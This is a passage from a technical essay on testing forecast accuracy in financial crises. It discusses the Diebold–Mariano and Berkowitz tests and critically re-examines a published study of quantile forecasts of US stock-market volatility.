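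If the date is unknown, the user can split the sample into a training period and a monitoring period and check which contains the largest squared differential. If the differentials are stable, the largest is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sample, so the false-alarm rate of this MAX procedure equals the monitoring period's share of the sample. Monitoring four of 80 quarters gives a rate of 5%, but monitoring a 50-day crisis at that rate would require 950 days of training data.

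Iacone and colleagues simulated two equally good forecasters, each of whom saw a noisy predictor. They then quadrupled the variance of the second forecaster's noise for part of an 80-observation sample. The table shows how often each test rejected at the 5% level.

| Period with extra noise | Diebold–Mariano | Fluctuation | S test | MAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 observations | 100% | 98.6% | 4.8% | 5.6% |
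| Last 20 | 54.7% | 88.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Last one | 4.7% | 3.4% | 42.6% | 33.5% |

No test does well in every row. The S and MAX tests miss a permanent difference because they are designed to detect a change in the differential rather than a nonzero average. They can also reject when only the spread of the differential has increased, since a few observations are not enough to distinguish a larger spread from a shifted mean. Volatility rises in every financial crisis, so a rejection during one does not establish that either forecast became relatively better.

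A short crisis can badly distort the standard test. Iacone and colleagues compared same-quarter forecasts of US nominal GDP from a survey of professionals with a benchmark of no growth. From 2000 to 2019, the survey's root mean squared error was 22% of the benchmark's, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic was −7.27 in the survey's favor. In the first three quarters of 2020, the survey did even better relative to the benchmark, which lowered the ratio to 16%. Yet the statistic shrank to −1.92, below the critical value of 2.03 in magnitude, and the fluctuation test also stopped rejecting equal accuracy.

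The S test detected a clear change, with a statistic of 7,576 against a critical value of 10.9. A version that weights the differentials by a covariance matrix estimated from the whole sample did not reject (0.21 against 1.92), because the burst had contaminated the matrix. With the matrix estimated from the earlier quarters alone, this version also rejected.

They recommend leaving short, highly unstable periods out of the evaluation. That worked well here because the crisis and the earlier years favored the same forecast. If the survey had failed in 2020, leaving those quarters out would have hidden its most important failure. It seems better to report the crisis separately, with the raw losses of both forecasts, even if the period is too short for a significance test.

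Tick loss limits the effect of a burst of extreme outcomes, but the log score does not. US crude oil fell to −$37.63 a barrel in April 2020, as Iacopini and colleagues note. A log-normal forecast of the oil price gives negative values zero density, so including that day would have left the Amisano–Giacomini statistic undefined.

### When the differential barely forgets

A model that adapts slowly after a crisis can forecast worse than its rival for months, which makes the loss differential strongly autocorrelated even without a sudden shift. If the correlation between successive days is ρ and decays geometrically with the lag, n days provide about as much information on the mean as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent days. For n = 250, that is about 13 independent days when ρ = 0.9 and fewer than three when ρ = 0.98.

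Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, study how strong dependence affects the test by letting ρ approach one as the sample grows. If ρ approaches one slowly enough, the test remains valid with a suitable bandwidth but loses power. If 1 − ρ is of order 1/n, the sample mean no longer converges. With a small bandwidth, the Diebold–Mariano statistic then grows without limit even if the forecasts are equally good. With a bandwidth proportional to the sample size, the statistic stays bounded, but its distribution has much fatter tails than the one used to compute the fixed-smoothing critical values. With either bandwidth, the statistic behaves the same way in large samples whether or not the null is true.

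Their simulations compare a forecaster who uses a persistent predictor but has a constant bias with one who always forecasts the long-run mean. The table shows rejection rates at the 5% level for 100 forecasts, using fixed-smoothing critical values. When the forecasts differ, the expected loss differential is the same in every row.

| Autocorrelation of the predictor | Equally good, M = 4 | Different, M = 4 | Equally good, M = 10 | Different, M = 10 |
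|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% | 99.5% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 9.8% | 33.6% | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 17.1% | 18.3% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.95 | 44.7% | 41.2% | 30.9% | 26.6% |

Some of the lost power comes from the larger variance of a more persistent predictor. But in the last row, the test rejects slightly more often when the forecasts are equally good than when they differ, so a rejection is no evidence of a difference. The larger bandwidth reduces false rejections but does not solve the problem.

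Coroneo and Iacone suggest testing the loss differential for a unit root, the extreme case in which shocks never fade. Failure to reject a unit root is a warning not to rely on the Diebold–Mariano test, but it doesn't prove that there is a unit root, because unit-root tests have little power in short samples. A sudden shift in the mean can produce the same result, so it also helps to plot the differential.

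Coroneo and Iacone illustrate the problem with 44 quarterly forecasts of euro-area inflation from 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, a simple autoregression had an average squared error of 0.135, compared with 1.418 for a constant forecast of 2%, the inflation target. The loss differential had a first autocorrelation of 0.86, and the unit-root test did not reject a unit root. With a small bandwidth of 2, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 4.1, which is highly significant. But the versions based on only the one or two slowest cycles, which control false rejections best, did not reject equal accuracy at the 5% level, despite the tenfold difference in loss. They conclude that it can be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor, persistent benchmark than to show that it beats a nearly equal rival.

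Estimating a model can create dependence between loss differentials that never fades. Coroneo and Iacone cite a counterexample that McCracken published in 2020, in which the forecaster estimates the model only once. In a simple case, outcomes are independent and standard normal. One forecaster always reports ȳ, the average of the first 250 days, and the other always reports 1/√250, or about 0.063. Before those 250 days are observed, the two forecasts have the same expected squared error. Once they are observed, ȳ is fixed, and the average difference in squared error converges to ȳ² − 1/250, which is almost never zero. In a long enough sample, the test therefore rejects equal accuracy with near certainty, although the unconditional null is true. A rolling window removes this permanent effect, but with a 250-day window the estimation errors stay correlated for almost a year.

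More data helps only if it contains new, largely independent episodes. For bounded loss differentials, Coroneo and Iacone also point to sequential methods such as those of Choe and Ramdas, which need no assumption about dependence.

### Errors that cancel in the Berkowitz test

A density forecast can pass the Berkowitz test over a period that includes a crisis even if it failed during the crisis. Forecasts do not always fail in a crisis, though. Christian Brownlees, Robert Engle and Bryan Kelly compared ARCH-family volatility models on data through 2008 and found that one-day forecasts tracked that autumn's surge in volatility well. They also found that even a month ahead, the surge should have stayed within risk managers' 1% confidence limits.

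Suppose a model adapts too little, so its densities are too wide in calm markets and too narrow in a crisis. The normal scores have mean zero and no autocorrelation, with a variance of 0.8 on 200 calm days and 1.8 on 50 crisis days. The overall variance is 1, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is about zero. For the crisis days alone, it would be about 10.6, above the critical value of 7.81.

Counting exceedances would not help much either. If the scores are normal in each period, outcomes exceed the 99% quantile forecast on 4.1% of crisis days and 0.5% of calm days. The overall rate is 1.2%, close to the expected 1%.

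Errors in the level of the forecast affect the Berkowitz statistic more. If the scores have variance 1 throughout but average −0.2 on the calm days and 0.8 in the crisis, their overall mean is zero, but the shift raises their overall variance to 1.16 and creates a first autocorrelation of about 0.13. The statistic is then around 7.5, just below the critical value. The test's autoregression can pick up part of a shift in the mean, but it has no term for a shift in the variance.

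The usual test for volatility clustering is an ARCH test on the squared scores, but it may lack power here. In the first example, the squared scores have an autocorrelation of about 0.06, no larger than its standard error with 250 days. Grouping days by a variable known beforehand works better. If the forecast is correct, z² − 1 should average zero in any group chosen this way. With the VIX indicator from the earlier example, a test that both group averages are zero gives a statistic of about 11, above the critical value of 5.99.

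If the threshold is unknown, the method of Odendahl and colleagues extends to such averages, and González-Rivera and Sun's instability tests do not require a state variable. Splitting the sample into calm and crisis years is simpler, as long as the split was not chosen using the losses.

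## What did the three tests show for stock-market volatility before and during the crises of 2007–2013?

Bonaccolto and Caporin (2016), in *The Determinants of Equity Risk and Their Forecasting Implications*, applied all three tests to forecasts of the distribution of US stock volatility through the subprime and European debt crises. They concluded that their forecasts were appropriate even in turbulent markets and better than a standard model's, particularly in the right tail. They reached the same conclusions in their working paper, Bonaccolto and Caporin (2014), *Modelling and Forecasting the Realized Range Conditional Quantiles*, though some of its figures and methods differ.

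### The data and the models

The data are one-minute prices of 16 large US companies, four of them banks, from January 2003 to June 2013. Bonaccolto and Caporin measured each stock's daily volatility from the gap between the highest and lowest price in short intervals of the day. Under ideal conditions, such a measure is about five times as efficient as the usual sum of squared returns. They corrected their measure for trading noise and price jumps. To measure market volatility, they used the first principal component, a weighted sum of the 16 series that explains 77% of their total variance.

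They forecast each quantile of market volatility v with its own regression,

q(τ) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)vₜ₋₁ + β₂(τ)v̄ₜ₋₁ + β₃(τ)VIXₜ₋₁ + β₄(τ)rₜ₋₁ + β₅(τ)Jₜ₋₁,

where v̄ is the average of v over five days, VIX is in logarithms, r is the return on the S&P 500 and J measures price jumps. The coefficients at each τ minimize the tick loss over the estimation window.

The coefficients differed a lot between quantiles. Over the full sample, β₁ was 0.24 at the 10% quantile, 0.45 at the median and 1.44 at the 90% quantile, so a volatile day raised the upper quantiles most and widened the next day's distribution. In rolling windows of 500 days, β₁ at high quantiles began to climb in the second half of 2007 and peaked between late 2008 and early 2009. At the 90% quantile, the previous day's volatility and the S&P return accounted for nearly all of the model's fit, and dropping the other three predictors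 lowered a measure of fit only from 0.749 to 0.747.

The competing model, HARX-GJR, uses the same five predictors for the mean of volatility and a GJR-GARCH equation for the variance of the error. Its shocks follow a normal-inverse Gaussian distribution, which can be skewed and fat-tailed. The forecast distribution can shift and widen from day to day, but a predictor can affect the upper and lower quantiles differently only through the variance.

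### From 49 quantiles to a density

Bonaccolto and Caporin made their forecasts from windows of only 100 days, which they moved forward ten days at a time. They estimated 49 quantiles, from 2% to 98% in steps of 2%. The Berkowitz and Amisano–Giacomini tests need a full distribution, which requires filling the gaps between the quantiles and extending the tails.

Separately estimated quantiles can also cross, with the 90% quantile above the 92% one, for example. The article solves this by sorting them. In the working paper, straight lines join neighboring quantiles of the distribution function, which is equivalent to Hua and Manzan's formula and makes the density flat between them. The article instead places a small bump, or kernel, on each quantile and adds up the bumps:

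f(y) = (1/(49h)) Σ K((y − qᵢ)/h),

where h is the width of the bump on either side.

*Constructing Density Forecasts from Quantile Regressions* (Mitchell, Poon and Zhu, 2024) compared several ways of building a density from quantiles, using simulations with 100 observations and no predictors. For a skewed, fat-tailed distribution, joining 19 quantiles with straight lines gave an average Kullback–Leibler distance from the true density of 0.02. The distance rose to 0.04 with 99 quantiles, because the outermost ones were noisy, and to 0.35 with four. Fitting a skewed t-distribution to four quantiles did about as well as joining 19 (0.03), but much worse when the true density had two peaks (0.30, compared with 0.03 for the 19 quantiles). The 49 quantiles used by Bonaccolto and Caporin therefore seem reasonable for the middle of the distribution.

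The tails are harder. Mitchell and colleagues extend each tail with a normal distribution that passes through the two outermost quantiles. Their forecasts of US output growth barely changed when they used other distributions, but volatility has a much longer right tail. For example, the log-normal volatility forecast with a median of 15 has 96% and 98% quantiles of 25.4 and 27.8. The table compares different extensions through these two points at a volatility of 50.

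| Tail above 27.8 | Probability of exceeding 50 | Normal score of 50 | Log score of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 1.6 million | 4.8 | −14.7 |
| Log-normal (the truth here) | 1 in 33,000 | 4.0 | −11.7 |
| Pareto | 1 in 4,400 | 3.5 | −10.3 |
| Kernel with h below 22 | 0 | infinite | minus infinity |

The last row applies to the article because its Epanechnikov kernel is zero beyond a distance h. Any outcome more than h above the highest quantile has zero density, which would make both the Berkowitz and Amisano–Giacomini statistics undefined. The reported statistics are finite, so either h was large enough to cover every outcome or the calculation replaced the zeros. The working paper does not state how it treats outcomes beyond the 2% and 98% quantiles.

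How a density is constructed can also determine the result of a comparison in a crisis. In their forecasts of output growth from 1993 to 2015, Mitchell and colleagues found that a density giving equal weight to each quantile had an average log score 0.81 below that of the skewed t-distribution, although its CRPS was 2% better. They attribute such gaps mainly to forecasting failures in the financial crisis, so they prefer the CRPS.

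### The reported results

None of the four Berkowitz statistics for the quantile model exceeds the 5% critical value of 7.81.

| Forecast of market volatility | Berkowitz statistic |
|---|---|
| Quantile model, whole period | 5.26 |
| Quantile model, calm half | 2.34 |
| Quantile model, crisis half | 5.39 |
| Quantile model with only yesterday's volatility and the S&P return | 2.60 |
| HARX-GJR | 113.88 |
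| HARX-GJR for the logarithm of volatility | 20.27 |

These figures are the same in both versions of the study, but the relative tests differ. In the next table, positive Amisano–Giacomini statistics and negative Diebold–Mariano statistics favor the quantile model over HARX-GJR.

| Test | Working paper, 2014 | Article, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Amisano–Giacomini, unweighted | 1.75 | 1.88 |
| Amisano–Giacomini, center | 1.08 | 1.65 |
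| Amisano–Giacomini, both tails | 2.11 | not reported |
| Amisano–Giacomini, right tail | 2.37 | 2.28 |
| Amisano–Giacomini, left tail | 0.40 | 1.30 |
| Diebold–Mariano, 10% quantile | −1.17 | −1.73 |
| Diebold–Mariano, median | −1.08 | −1.73 |
| Diebold–Mariano, 90% quantile | −4.93 | −2.69 |

Every statistic favors the quantile model. In the article, only the right-tail weight and the 90% quantile give significant results.

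### How many forecasts did the Berkowitz test use?

In the working paper, each 100-day window gives one score for the test. The analysis with 500-day windows produced 2,133 sets of coefficients, which implies about 2,632 usable days. Moving a 100-day window through those days in steps of ten gives 254 scores, or 127 in each half. According to the article, Bonaccolto and Caporin kept the coefficients fixed for ten days but made a new forecast every day, which would give about 2,530 scores.

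Yet the Berkowitz statistics are the same to two decimals in both versions, for market volatility and for all 16 stocks, even though the article builds its densities differently. The most likely explanation is that Bonaccolto and Caporin updated the relative tests but kept the earlier Berkowitz results, which would then be based on 254 scores.

The size of the statistics points the same way. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, proved that even a correctly specified quantile regression covers too few new outcomes. With d predictors and n independent observations, an upper quantile forecast at level τ covers a share of roughly

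τ − (τ − ½) · d/n.

With five predictors and 100 days, the 98% quantile would cover 95.6% of outcomes, and even that figure is too high so far into the tail. A fit that lies on or above 101 outcomes typically touches six of them, one for each coefficient, including the intercept. If the day to be forecast is one of those six, a fit to the other 100 days will usually fall below that day's outcome. Outcomes therefore exceed even the highest possible fit on nearly 6% of days, instead of the intended 2%.

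The same happens at the 2% quantile. If every outcome outside the two outer quantiles is treated as only just outside, the normal scores have a variance of about 1.2. The Berkowitz statistic would then average about 7 with 254 scores and about 40 with 2,530. The statistics for the 16 individual stocks average 6.5. With two predictors, outcomes fall beyond each outer quantile on about 3% of days and the variance stays close to 1, which fits the restricted model's lower statistic of 2.60. These calculations assume that days are independent, but they make 254 scores much more plausible than 2,530.

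They also suggest that the full model does not fit well. The Berkowitz statistic averages about 3 for correct forecasts, however strongly the stocks move together, so an average of 6.5 is high. The test rejected the quantile model for six of the 16 stocks. Bonaccolto and Caporin blame predictors that are insignificant in many windows, mainly the jump measure, and suggest keeping only the significant ones in each window and at each quantile. It is convincing that superfluous predictors add noise, but 100 days are too few to select predictors this way. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) recommends the usual normal inference only if there are at least 15 to 20 tail observations per predictor. Here there are two at the 90% quantile and 0.4 at the 98% quantile.

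### How much does the pass in the crisis prove?

With 127 scores, the sample variance has to reach about 1.4 before the Berkowitz test rejects the model on variance alone. If the true variance in the crisis were 1.3, volatility would exceed its 99% quantile forecast about twice as often as it should, but the test would still fail to reject the model nearly 60% of the time. The statistic of 5.39 is compatible with a sample variance of 1.32.

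The scores are also ten trading days apart, so the test's autocorrelation term can easily miss errors that last only a few days. The most volatile weeks have little effect on the result, because the 76 trading days from the collapse of Lehman Brothers in mid-September 2008 to the end of that year supply only seven or eight scores.

The dates of the two halves are uncertain too. Bonaccolto and Caporin describe the halves as equally long and put the split in mid-2007, but a split then leaves about four years of forecasts before it and six after. Equal halves would split around June 2008, putting the first year of the subprime crisis in the "calm" half. If the split was in mid-2007, the crisis part has about 150 scores and the limit for the variance is still 1.36.

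The published statistics for the two halves add up to 7.73, which is 2.47 more than the statistic for the whole period. This difference is approximately a likelihood-ratio statistic, with three degrees of freedom, for testing whether the mean, variance and autocorrelation of the scores were the same in both halves. It is far from significant, so there is no sign that the forecasts deteriorated in the crisis, but a test on so few scores would detect only a large deterioration.

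### Was the advantage in the right tail?

The significant Amisano–Giacomini result depends on the weight Φ, which emphasizes the right tail only mildly and can favor a density that puts too much probability there. The test also standardizes outcomes using the latest 100 days, so a volatility that was extreme in October 2008 would have looked ordinary by early 2009.

The results for individual stocks don't support a special advantage in the right tail either. The table gives the number of stocks, out of 16, for which the quantile model was significantly better than HARX-GJR.

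| Test | Working paper, 2014 | Article, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Amisano–Giacomini, right tail | 10 | 11 |
| Amisano–Giacomini, left tail | 2 | 12 |
| Diebold–Mariano, 10% quantile | 9 | 7 |
| Diebold–Mariano, median | 15 | 14 |
| Diebold–Mariano, 90% quantile | 16 | 14 |

In the working paper, the log-score advantage is mostly on the right side of the distribution. In the article, it is as common on the left as on the right, and the tick-loss advantage is as common at the median as at the 90% quantile.

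At least one of the new figures looks wrong. For Hewlett-Packard, the article reports Amisano–Giacomini statistics of 2.80 for the right tail, 5.32 for the left and 16.62 without weights. The two tail weights add up to one and both weighted differences have the same sign each day, so the unweighted statistic should not exceed about 6 unless the daily differences had strong negative autocorrelation.

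The Diebold–Mariano result at the 90% quantile is the most robust finding. It requires no weight and no density beyond the 98% quantile, and its sign was the same for market volatility and all 16 stocks in both versions. However, the stocks went through the same crises, so they are far from independent evidence.

The size of the advantage is less certain. For market volatility, the statistic shrank from −4.93 to −2.69. The new density construction can't explain this, because tick loss depends only on the quantile. If the article used ten times as many forecasts, a steady advantage with uncorrelated differentials would have roughly tripled the statistic. Either the daily differentials were strongly correlated or the advantage was smaller on the added days.

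The results of the relative tests also depend on the choice of rival model. Taking logarithms cut the Berkowitz statistic of HARX-GJR from 113.88 to 20.27, but the relative tests appear to use the version without logarithms, so the quantile model beat a model already known to fit badly. It is unclear whether it would also beat the logarithmic version.

### A re-analysis that could settle the rest

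A new study could use the same data but issue forecasts every day and estimate the models on 500 days, the window that Bonaccolto and Caporin used to track the coefficients. This would leave about 2,130 forecasts. The 98% quantile would then cover 97.5% of outcomes, by the formula of Bai and colleagues. The shortfall from 98% would be smaller with only two predictors at high quantiles.

Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, offer further corrections. One raises the nominal level τ until the forecasts cover the right share of outcomes in leave-one-out checks, which predict each observation from a fit to all the others. In their simulations at the 90% level, this worked with at least ten observations per predictor. With fewer, no level was high enough, so they also had to shrink the coefficients. The corresponding limit for a 98% quantile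 rules out adjusting the level alone with 100 days and five predictors. Their method assumes independent observations, so its accuracy would need checking on volatility data.

The simplest check for the crisis period is to count how many outcomes fall between neighboring quantile forecasts, which requires no density. In the 250 days after Lehman's collapse, about 25 outcomes should exceed the 90% quantile and five the 98% quantile. An expected count of five is too small for a precise test, but 15 outcomes above the 98% quantile would be clear evidence that the forecasts understated risk. One could then run the Berkowitz test with several tail extensions and report the results side by side.

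The comparison should include HARX-GJR in logarithms and the two-predictor quantile model as competing models. Summing the tick losses at the 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% quantiles would give a proper right-tail score that does not depend on the density beyond the last quantile. If the far tail matters, the censored likelihood score is the natural choice, again computed with more than one tail extension.

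Later data would help most with the question about crises, because the original sample contains only two. For example, the 3,617 days that Dimitriadis and Puke used also include the market crash of March 2020.
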